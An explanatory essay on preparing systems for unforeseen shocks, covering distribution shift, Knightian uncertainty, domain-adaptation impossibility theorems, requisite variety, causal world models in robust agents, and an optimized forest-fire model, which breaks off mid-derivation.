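# Can a system be prepared for crises no one has foreseen? Robustness to unknown distribution shift

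## What it means to prepare for a crisis no one has named

A system is robust to unknown distribution shift if it can cope when conditions differ from those its designers had in mind, in ways that nobody described beforehand. The system may be a sea wall, a hospital, a bank or a machine-learning model. Engineers, economists, ecologists and computer scientists have worked on the problem, often under different names.

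According to *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012), engineers in Japan had designed sea walls for an expected maximum wave of 5.7 m, but the tsunami that struck in March 2011 was about 14 m. It breached the walls and shut down nuclear power stations' backup diesel generators, which stood where they did on the assumption that the walls would hold. The second line of protection therefore depended on the same estimate as the first. A higher wall would have dealt with this particular wave, but it is much less obvious what to build when nobody knows which estimate is wrong.

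### Distribution shift

A distribution, in statistics, describes which cases occur and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions on which people built or trained a system and the conditions it meets in use. Take a model that predicts a label Y from an input X, say a diagnosis from a set of symptoms. What matters is the joint probability P(X,Y), meaning how often each input turns up together with each label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

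$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given an input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A vision model that learned from daytime pictures goes to work at night, to take the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pictures are darker.
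- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In flu season a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, though flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.
- **Concept shift, or concept drift:** P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives this example along with job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness.

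Concept drift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is exactly what such a model tries to estimate.

Real shifts usually mix these types. Many American hospitals run software that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts in the three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case with alerts in the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The mix of patients had changed, serious infection had probably become more common among them, and a new disease may have altered what a given set of readings meant. Alert counts alone can't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

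A change in conditions can also leave the data largely unchanged. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of clinical AI models, found no shift after two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage in 2015. It also found that models transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way round.

A bigger limitation of the formulas is that they take the lists of inputs and labels as given. When a new disease appears, the correct label is missing from Y. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, but the definition requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, and a class no one has seen has no past P(X|Y). Economists have argued about this kind of gap for a century.

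### Risk, uncertainty and the case against the distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure. Champagne producers cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is practically constant, so they can treat the loss as a cost like labour or glass. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a regular cost, by pooling many building owners. Knight's example of true uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make an estimate and have a sense of how good it is, but cannot calculate a frequency because there aren't enough sufficiently similar decisions to compare.

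Knight distinguished three sources of a probability: the symmetry of a die, an insurer's records, and an estimate made with no valid basis for grouping cases. Records and estimates differ in degree, since nothing in experience is wholly unique. The extreme case, which Knight mentioned almost in passing, is events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

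*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) relates Knight's idea to "unknown unknowns", which lie at that far end. The manufacturer could at least list what might happen to the factory. For unforeseen crises, the useful sense of Knightian uncertainty is the narrower one, in which no one can attach probabilities because no one knows all the possible outcomes.

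Many economists have rejected the distinction. Milton Friedman called it invalid and wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The economist John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, traces this view to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked between the wars and treated probability as a degree of personal belief. Ramsey based his argument on betting. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. That person spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities can be led into a guaranteed loss of this kind, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

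The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) built the more general version in *Foundations of Statistics*. He defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to every state of the world, and lays down postulates about preferences among acts. For example, someone who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, must like A at least as well as C. Likewise, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the election should buy it without waiting for the result. The full set of postulates yields personal probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, write that whoever accepts the postulates must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability, the re-election of Donald Trump as much as the toss of a fair coin.

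The weak point, I should think most engineers would notice, is the list of states.

Savage's own example is a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage doubles the list of possible states from two to four. This works for any doubt the cook can put into words, but not for possibilities that have not occurred to the cook.

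Savage recognized part of the difficulty, calling it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life in advance for every contingency. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan this way. Savage's theory is meant for "small worlds", simplified problems where such planning is feasible. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that in a large world, some contingencies cannot be planned for before they arise. Savage had no rule for choosing the small world and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

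Nobody can specify what consequence a design would have in an unforeseen state, so a defender of Friedman can't compare two designs just by adding a state called "something else" and giving it a probability of, say, 5%.

Kay replies instead that rational people do not bet on most things and generally respond to uncertainty by saying "I don't know". Before Covid-19, Kay and Mervyn King wrote that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that does not yet exist. Yet Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. This seems right about gambling, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose the height of a sea wall. Any height amounts to a bet that protection from higher waves is not worth the extra concrete. Friedman's "as if" still holds in the limited sense that an observer can infer some odds from any finished design, but the engineer cannot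 use those odds to decide how high to build.

Scholars also disagree about what Knight meant. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight accepted subjective probabilities and used "uncertainty" for situations where insurance markets collapse, either because insured people take less care or because the people with the highest risks are the most eager to buy insurance. Kay regards this as rewriting history. Knight's text gives some support to both views. He grants that business people estimate the chance that their estimates are right, but he calls treating that chance as an objective probability "fatally misleading".

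It is possible to prepare for unexpected situations without first listing them. Lehman and colleagues point out that an aeroplane with just enough fuel for its route may do marginally better on a normal day, but one with spare fuel copes better with many unexpected situations.

### Resilience, interfaces and filters

Carpenter and colleagues, a group of ecologists and economists, call the two kinds of preparation specified and general resilience. Specified resilience is the ability of a given part of a system to withstand a given kind of shock. Land managers in Australia, for example, try to keep the water table away from the level at which salt ruins the soil. General resilience is the capacity to absorb shocks of all kinds, including unforeseen ones. Carpenter and colleagues consider it far more difficult to build, and they list conditions that favour it, including diversity and reserves.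 It also has a drawback when no shock occurs. Spare fuel, a modest form of general resilience, adds weight to an aeroplane even on flights that don't need it.

An engineer can test a system's specified resilience by simulating the specified shock. General resilience is harder to test because any test must use a particular shock. Passing it shows only that the system has specified resilience to that shock, and engineers can only infer its resilience to others.

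Testing parts separately can also miss failures at interfaces, the points where a system exchanges something with its surroundings or with another system. An interface is untested if nobody has tried that exchange under the conditions that arise. For example, a hospital might start its backup generator every month and separately test the pump that lifts fuel from a tank in the basement. Both pass, but both tests take place with the mains on, and the pump runs on mains power. In a real blackout, the generator starts, burns the fuel in its small upper tank, and stops because the pump has no power. No part was faulty, but the hospital had never tried to run the pump without the mains. The Japanese generators similarly depended on the sea walls to keep the ground around them dry.

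A filter is an event or test that only some designs survive, such as the monthly generator test or a tsunami. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as a long series of filters: organisms vary, unforeseen changes remove those that cannot cope, and a few lineages survive repeatedly, such as the coelacanth, a fish that has persisted for 400 million years. They contrast this with the usual practice in machine learning, where people anticipate problems, train a system on them and release it. However, filters do not separate skill from luck very well, and having survived past shocks is reassuring only if the next one has something in common with them.

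### Three cases

Shared structure is whatever a new situation has in common with past ones, in a form the system can use. People often confuse three cases that differ in how much shared structure there is.

The easiest kind of crisis to prepare for is **an unknown member of a known family**, where someone has described the set of possible shocks in advance but doesn't know which one will occur. An insurer, for example, does not know which building will burn but knows a good deal about fires. A designer can prepare for the typical shock in the set or, in worst-case design, for the most damaging one.

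A crisis can also be **a new combination of familiar parts**. Flooding can set off landslides on slopes that a fire has already stripped, and ecologists call such events compound disturbances. There may be separate plans for the fire and the flood but none for both together. Knight gives some reason for optimism. He argues that nature's variety comes from different arrangements of a limited number of properties, which is how a finite mind can cope with the world. But knowing the parts is not always enough to predict what the combination will do. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar mushroom, which may combine features of species a person knows to be edible and still be deadly.

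The hardest case is a shock unrelated to anything seen before. Mad cow disease comes fairly close because, as Carpenter and colleagues note, no one foresaw that changes in animal feeding would cause it. But vets still had experience with other diseases. Perhaps every real crisis shares something with earlier ones, even if very little.

The tsunami is hard to classify because everyone in Japan knew about tsunamis, but the family in the plan was "waves up to 5.7 m", which excludes a 14 m wave. We should judge it by the description people used when they prepared, because in hindsight we can always find a wider one. Planners are especially likely to set such limits too low where distributions are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Earthquake magnitudes, flood damages and wildfire sizes all have fat-tailed distributions, and Carpenter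 and colleagues warn that past records are a highly misleading guide to the size of the next event.

The same event can also belong to different cases for different systems. Covid-19 was an unknown member of a known family for epidemiologists who expected a new virus, but sepsis software built before 2020 had no records of the disease.

### What counts as robust

People use "robust" for at least three aims. The first is unchanged performance, where a power station's walls keep floodwater out and the station keeps running. The second is tolerable failure, where the water gets in and the station stops producing electricity but harms nobody. The third is fast recovery, where the water damages the station but operators soon get it working again.

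Lehman and colleagues accept either of the first two, since they define robustness as the capacity "to succeed or at least fail gracefully" in novel situations. Carpenter and colleagues put more weight on reorganising after a disturbance, and warn that the longer a community stays in a disturbed state, the harder it is for it to recover. Recovery usually requires adaptation, which means changing behaviour after a shock arrives rather than withstanding it unchanged.

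The aims compete for money, and a system can achieve one while failing at another. A flight that uses its spare fuel to divert to a second airport has not performed as planned, but everyone on board is safe. Quick fixes after a disaster may also do harm in the long run.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Testing preparation for unlisted shocks is difficult because writing a shock down for the test puts it on a list. Researchers get around this to different degrees, and they tend to give up control over the test as the surprises become more genuine.

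Theorems offer the most certainty. They can show that no method succeeds against every possible shift, or that a method succeeds under stated assumptions, but they can't show that the world meets those assumptions. Mathematical models can estimate what a system must give up to be protected against a set of shocks, but the modeller chooses that set. Simulated evolution can show whether variation and filtering produce designs that cope with changes they were never exposed to, although a programmer wrote the rules for how the environment changes.

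Experiments on trained machine-learning models measure performance on a held-out domain, a kind of data that researchers use only for testing. Blind tests go further, because one team invents the changes and hides them from the team that builds the agent. The builders face real surprises, but only ones the first team could think of.

Deployed machines, such as driverless taxis, meet situations that no experimenter arranged. Outsiders depend on what operators record and disclose, and can rarely find out how another design would have handled the same situation. Nuclear plants, health systems and banks have faced the largest shocks, but comparisons between designs are weakest there because each crisis happens only once, and afterwards it is easy to pick out the reserve that happened to matter.

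## What theorems rule out and what they require

Theorems about learning and control apply to every system that meets their assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Some set limits on how well a system can prepare for the unknown, and others describe what a system must have learned if it can handle the unknown.

### No free lunch

The best-known limit comes from David Wolpert, who proved in the 1990s that all learning methods have the same average performance on unseen inputs if every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert and William Macready proved the same for search methods, which look for the best of many options, such as the shortest delivery route. People call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

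Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label yes or no. That allows eight labellings. A learner finds out that A and B are both yes, which leaves two:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Labelling 2 | yes | yes | no |

Any prediction for C is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so every learner is right half the time, even one that predicts that C has the opposite label to A and B.

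The score looks better if we count all three inputs. A learner who remembers the labels for A and B and guesses the label for C gets five sixths of them right on average. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that many guarantees in learning theory count seen inputs this way. In a crisis, most inputs are unseen, like C.

The usual reply is that nature does not pick worlds evenly from all the possible ones. If C resembles A and B, and similar things share a label 90% of the time, then "yes" is right 90% of the time. Wolpert has no quarrel with this and does not recommend believing in an even spread. His formula for performance allows for any spread at all:

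$$\text{expected performance} = \sum_f P(f) \times (\text{performance on } f)$$

Here f stands for a possible problem and P(f) for the probability that it occurs. A method does well if it handles the problems with high P(f) well. Knowing that P(f) is uneven isn't enough, because the likely problems could be the ones the method handles badly. In a world where C differs from A and B 90% of the time, the sensible learner is right only 10% of the time. Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem that averages over all possible P(f)'s, and again no method does better than any other.

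Even ordinary scientific practice depends on such an assumption. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, training each method on the rest, and keeping the method that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst one instead. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well. Researchers would never work this way, but no one has managed to state formally the assumption that justifies keeping the best method.

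So the reply succeeds, but it implies that a method works only because it matches the world. An unforeseen shock may change the regularities on which that match depends. A designer therefore needs some reason to think that the particular regularities the method relies on will survive the shock, not just a general belief that the world is orderly.

### How different can the new domain be?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put numbers on the resemblance that a learner needs. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then goes to work for a new user. They prove that, for any rule h the learner might choose from a set of rules H,

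$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

- **ε_S(h) and ε_T(h)** are the rule's error rates in the old domain (the source) and the new one (the target).
- **d** is a distance between the inputs in the two domains. Take any two rules in H and see how often they disagree in each domain. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules.
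- **λ** is the combined error, over both domains, of the best single rule for both.

If the filter misjudges 3% of the old mail, the largest gap is 5 percentage points, and the best joint rule misjudges 1% of the old mail and 2% of the new mail, then the filter will misjudge at most 11% of the new mail.

The proof compares the filter with the joint rule. On new mail, the filter's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on old mail plus half of d. On old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

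Engineers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the closer the domains. But this requires a sample of new inputs, and checking λ also requires labels from the new domain, so engineers can do neither before an unforeseen crisis.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do without these conditions if it has no labels from the new domain. This holds even if the algorithm can assume covariate shift, with P(Y|X) unchanged.

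Consider a line of 2,000 numbered points, where the training data contain only odd points, all labeled no, and the new domain contains only even points. In one possible world the even points are all no, and in another they are all yes. In either world, P(Y|X) is trivially the same in both domains, because no point occurs in both. The inputs are also distributed similarly, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even ones. The learner receives identical data in the two worlds, so whatever it predicts, its error rates on the new domain in the two worlds add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them, and more data of the same kind won't help.

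One construction makes every learner fail when the training and test input distributions are close but there may be no single rule that predicts well on both. A similar construction makes every learner fail when such a rule exists but the input distributions are far apart. Learning can succeed when the distributions are close and such a rule exists, and assuming covariate shift as well then adds nothing.

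These are worst cases, and real problems are rarely so adversarial. Still, common remedies fail in the same way. One remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with indistinguishable training data. With plentiful data, reweighting in one task turns a rule that is always wrong in the new domain into one that is almost always right, and it does the reverse in the other task. Another remedy trains a network on features that make the two domains look the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proposition that matching the inputs cannot create labels where the old domain has no information. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number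 of possible inputs grows.

### Having enough responses

A system that correctly predicts a shock may still be unable to deal with it. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), addressed this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Ashby imagines a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response a regulator can make, and an outcome in each cell. No outcome appears twice in a column, so a regulator that always responds in the same way gets a different outcome for every disturbance. With nine disturbances and three responses, the best it can do is to narrow the outcomes to three, because each response can produce the desired outcome only once. Holding the outcome constant would take nine responses. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. If we measure variety V by the logarithm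 of these numbers, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$V_{\text{outcome}} \ge V_{\text{disturbance}} - V_{\text{response}} - K$$

In the law of requisite variety, K stands for buffering, the variety that the surroundings absorb before the regulator acts. Ashby illustrates the law with a press photographer who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure.

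A regulator can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, although people often shorten the law to "a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances". *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) explains that disturbances count as one if the same response deals with them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with many foods and poisons by two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. A single response can therefore also deal with disturbances no one has foreseen. A hospital's backup generator, for example, deals with a storm, a cyberattack and a cause nobody has thought of, provided that they all show up as a loss of mains power.

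Principia Cybernetica also recommends maximising a system's internal variety to prepare for unforeseeable events. This is sensible, but the law gives only the minimum variety needed. A regulator also needs information about the disturbance to choose the right response, and in a new crisis nobody knows what is in the table's cells. Responses must also be large enough, as *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues. For example, having a hundred ways to fix a burst pipe does not help a town stop a 14 m wave.

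### Robust agents and causal models

Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", proves a weaker theorem than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, note that the theorem shows only that some best regulator responds in a fixed way to each state of the system, and that response could be trivial. They set out to prove something closer to the 1970 title.

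A **causal model** is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable with the probability of its values given its direct causes. It also predicts what happens when something outside the system sets a variable. To find out, you drop that variable's own table and keep the rest:

$$P(v \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\, v_i \notin x} P(v_i \mid \text{direct causes of } v_i)$$

This holds for every outcome v in which the variables x have the values imposed on them. **Regret** is how much expected score, or utility U, an agent loses by following its policy π instead of the best policy π*:

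$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The theorem covers shifts that Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples are fixing the temperature at zero, adding five degrees to it, and swapping yes and no. The theorem also covers random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no retraining.

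The agent must make a single decision that doesn't affect its surroundings in any way that changes the score. Classifying an image qualifies, but steering a robot doesn't. The task must also have no decision that is best in all circumstances, because an agent could then always make that decision and ignore the world.

Under these conditions, knowing the agent's best policy for every such shift is enough to work out the causal model of everything that influences the score. The result holds for "almost all" tasks. Exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the scores but never their average.

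To see how the proof works, take a farmer who decides each evening whether to cover the crops. The farmer scores 1 for covering them on a frosty night or leaving them uncovered on a frost-free night, and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows nothing about weather wants to learn p, the probability of frost under a clear sky, and does so by posing imaginary nights. With probability q something forces the sky to be clear and frost takes its course, and with probability 1 − q there is certainly no frost. When q is 1 the farmer covers the crops, and when q is 0 the farmer does not. At some point in between, the farmer is indifferent. Suppose this happens at q = 0.625. On the clear nights covering gains 2p − 1 on average, and on the others it loses 1, so

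$$0.625\,(2p - 1) = 0.375 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.8$$

The observer does the same for cloudy skies and gets, say, 0.1. This differs from the 0.8 for clear skies, so the sky influences frost. If the farmer's choices about ordinary nights imply a frost probability of 0.45, half of all nights must be clear, because half of 0.8 plus half of 0.1 is 0.45. If nothing else affects both sky and frost, the observer has now worked out the full causal model from the farmer's choices alone.

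The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that, with more variables, the agent must know how the direct causes affect the score, then what affects those causes, and so on.

Real agents are imperfect, so they may not switch at exactly the optimal point. A farmer with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between about q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, and the observer could then tell only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing from the model. They also recovered models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. In the other direction, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

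The farmer does not need a diagram. A rule of thumb inherited from a grandparent is enough if it gives the right answer for every shift, because it then contains the same information as the model.

This helps explain why past data may not be enough. Because a joint distribution can be factored either way, a model in which flu causes fever and a model in which fever causes flu fit the same data equally well. But they make different predictions about what happens when a hospital gives everyone a drug that lowers fever. The number of flu cases stays the same if flu causes fever, but falls if fever causes flu. A learner that has to cope with both kinds of shift must find out which causes which, and records of flu and fever alone will not usually show this.

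### Shocks that are missing from the model

An agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope if told what the shift was, because it could ignore the information. Richens and Everitt conclude that unknown shifts require all the knowledge that known shifts do. This extends the theorem to surprises about which intervention occurs, but not to surprises about which variables exist.

Mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the variables in the model, so extreme shocks are not a problem in themselves. A 14 m wave is covered if wave height is a variable and 14 m is one of its possible values. But Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude shifts that change the set of variables.

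Suppose locusts arrive in a region that has never had any. The farmer's model contains only sky and frost, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply if "locusts" was a variable all along, with the value "none" in every past year. This reading is fair because Richens and Everitt assume a complete set of variables exists whether or not the agent observes them. The arrival of locusts is then an ordinary intervention, and a farmer who is robust to it must know what locusts do to crops. The farm's records can't teach this, because they contain no year with locusts. The knowledge has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a neighbouring country or from experience with other insects.

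A system can also do tolerably well with almost no model. Suppose the scores were changed so that covering the crops always earned 0.9, while leaving them uncovered earned 1 without frost and 0 with it. A farmer who covered them every night would never have a regret above 0.1, and would not need to know anything about the weather. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees an accurate model only when regret is small compared with what is at stake. The covers may also keep off some locusts. Like an aeroplane's spare fuel, they provide protection in exchange for a small regular sacrifice, and the theorem doesn't imply that such protection needs much understanding.

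### Extensions and doubts since 2025

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a parallel argument about new goals instead of new environments: an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned how its environment responds to actions. The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model recoverable from a randomised agent is less accurate.

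*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is the extension that matters most for unforeseen shocks. In the earlier theorems, the agent is in effect told which domain it is in, but here it has only its own history. The paper considers two domains in which a good agent is likely to reach the same state, but the right actions at that state are incompatible. For example, a driver might reach a fork and have to turn left in one domain and right in the other. The paper proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must arrive with different memories in each, and that the closer it is to the best score, the less those memories can overlap.

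So if nothing before the fork differs between the domains, no agent can do well in both. This is the same problem as with the odd and even points. Robustness to a hidden shift therefore depends on the agent receiving warning signs before the decision and remembering them.

Others question what it means for a system to "have" a model. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that the older regulator theorem has been proved only in limited settings, and offers a version based on how far a regulator simplifies the system's output. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but not that the observer must. Those beliefs need not describe the real environment. Savage's theorem has a similar weakness, since the beliefs it derives fit a person's choices but may be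 false. Richens and Everitt get a true model because they make a stronger assumption, that the agent succeeds across a huge set of shifts. No real agent has met that condition, and an agent that copes with ten shifts may have learned only fragments of the model.

How an agent might acquire such a model is a separate problem. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a system learned from recordings of several agents whose behavior experimenters altered. The stronger the alterations, the better the system recovered the causal mechanisms and the more accurate it was in unfamiliar conditions. This fits the theory, since a system that observes only an undisturbed world learns little about what disturbances do.

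### What this means for the three cases

The theorems are fairly encouraging when the shock is **an unknown member of a known family**. A designer can check the distance and the joint rule for each member, or count the responses the family requires. The planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) assigns probabilities to both the current state and the domain it might be in, and updates them as evidence arrives. Worst-case methods, including distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), need no probabilities for the members but still need a list of them. All these methods lose their guarantees if the real shock is not on the list.

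Whether a system can handle **a new combination of familiar parts** depends on whether those parts affect the same thing. If a fire closes a road and a flood closes a power station, and neither affects the other, a causal model can predict both from separate experience by multiplying its probability tables. Landslides are harder to predict because fire and flood act on the same slope. The table for landslides needs a row for "burnt and flooded", which can't be filled in from slopes that were only burnt or only flooded. With ten yes/no causes acting on one effect, the table has 1,024 rows. Engineers can fill in missing rows by using physics or by assuming, for example, that effects add up, but the predictions then depend on those assumptions.

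For **a shock unrelated to anything seen before**, past data can't favour one prediction over another. Two possibilities remain. One is protection that works without a prediction, such as buffers and responses that serve for many disturbances. The other is adaptation, because the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues hold only while the learner has no labels from the new domain. A single even point with the label yes rules out the world in which all of them are no. *A theory of learning from different domains* also shows how to combine a few new labels with a large stock of old ones, by minimising

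$$\alpha \times (\text{error on new data}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{error on old data})$$

The best weight α depends on how far apart the domains are and how much data there is from each. When the old domain is very different from the new one, relying mostly on the new cases works better, even if there are only a few. But those cases come from the crisis itself, so the system has to survive long enough to collect them.

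## A forest model and the price of designing for the worst case

Spare fuel, backup generators and other all-purpose protection cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so designers must decide how much to build and where to put it. Carlson and Doyle study this decision in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using an imaginary forest. They say a system has **highly optimized tolerance**, or HOT, when engineers or natural selection have tuned it to a particular pattern of hazards. Such a system handles that pattern very well, but it can fail badly if the pattern changes or if one of its parts has a small flaw.

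### Sparks, patches and firebreaks

The forest is a grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on a cell. It does nothing if the cell is empty, but if the cell holds a tree, it starts a fire that spreads from neighbour to neighbour until every connected tree has burnt. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over all the cells where the spark might land. A forester knows how likely a spark is in each cell and wants the highest yield.

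Planting at random works badly because, above a certain density, the trees join into one enormous cluster and a single spark can burn most of it. Lines of empty cells act as firebreaks, so each fire burns only one patch and the forest can be much denser. Carlson and Doyle planted a 32-by-32 grid one tree at a time, always choosing the cell that raised the expected yield most, and got yields above 0.9.

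Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated how large the patches should be. They treat the forest as a continuous area of size 1. The edge of a patch with area s has a length proportional to √s, so a forest with patches of that size needs firebreak in proportion to √s/s, or 1/√s, per unit of area. If p is the spark density (the chance of a spark per unit of area at a given place), the average yield is

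$$Y = 1 - \int p\,s\;dA \;-\; c\int \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\;dA$$

The integral of ps is the average area that burns. The other integral, multiplied by a cost constant c, is the land that the forester gives up for firebreaks. Smaller patches reduce the burnt area but take more firebreak. At the best patch size, a small change in s makes no difference to the yield, so the derivative is zero at every place:

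$$p = \frac{c}{2}\,s^{-3/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \left(\frac{c}{2p}\right)^{2/3} \propto\; p^{-2/3}$$

A place with eight times the spark density therefore gets patches a quarter the size. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, all patches are the same size.

Where sparks are rare, the best design has a few very large patches. Most fires are then small, but occasionally a spark lands in a large patch. For several bell-shaped spark patterns, Newman and colleagues show that the probability of a fire of at least size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), so fires that reach size 4s are one eighth as common as fires that reach size s. This is a power law, one kind of fat-tailed distribution. The optimal design allows large fires because preventing them would take more land than they burn on average.

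### Two regions and a swap

Imagine a forest with two regions of equal size, north and south. The spark lands in the north with probability 0.9 and in the south with probability 0.1. The density is nine times as high in the north, so if the best patch size there is k, the best patch size in the south is 9^(2/3) × k, or 4.33k. The expected loss is

$$0.9 \times k + 0.1 \times 4.33k = 1.33k$$

Now suppose the climate changes and the two chances swap, while the firebreaks stay where they are. The expected loss triples:

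$$0.1 \times k + 0.9 \times 4.33k = 3.99k$$

The forester could have spread the same amount of firebreak evenly. The uneven design uses an amount proportional to 1/√k + 1/√(4.33k), which is 1.48/√k. An even design with patches of size s uses 2/√s. The two amounts are equal when s = 1.82k, so the forest would lose 1.82k wherever the spark landed.

The even design has the lowest worst-case expected loss for this pair of spark patterns. Any other way of dividing the same firebreak makes the patches larger in one region, which raises the expected loss above 1.82k under the pattern that sends most sparks there. Compared with the other design, the even one loses 0.49k more on average in a season with the usual sparks and 2.17k less in a season with the chances swapped. A forester choosing between the two would therefore do better on average with the even design if the chances were swapped in more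 than about 18% of seasons.

Carlson and Doyle report a similar result for a finer pattern. When sparks fall uniformly on a forest optimized for a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, larger fires are more likely than smaller ones, because large patches are easier to hit.

Neither design helps if a strong wind carries embers across all the firebreaks. Unlike a swap, which changes where sparks land, the wind changes how far a fire spreads. The whole forest burns whether its patches are even or uneven, and the land under the firebreaks is wasted. Even a single tree growing in a firebreak can do damage, because it joins two patches and a fire in either burns both, whereas one extra tree makes little difference to a randomly planted forest. The calculation of the best patch size leaves out both problems because it assumes that firebreaks always work.

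### A forester who dislikes large fires

So far the forester has cared only about the average. Newman and colleagues also consider one who is especially averse to large losses. This forester maximises the average of

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 the formula gives the plain optimum again. Lower values mean more risk aversion. With α = −3, for instance, losing one more tree matters 16 times as much when half the forest has already burnt as when none has. For any α below zero, losing the entire forest is infinitely bad.

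With a fixed amount of firebreak, the best patches now satisfy

$$p\,s^{3/2}\,(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \text{constant}$$

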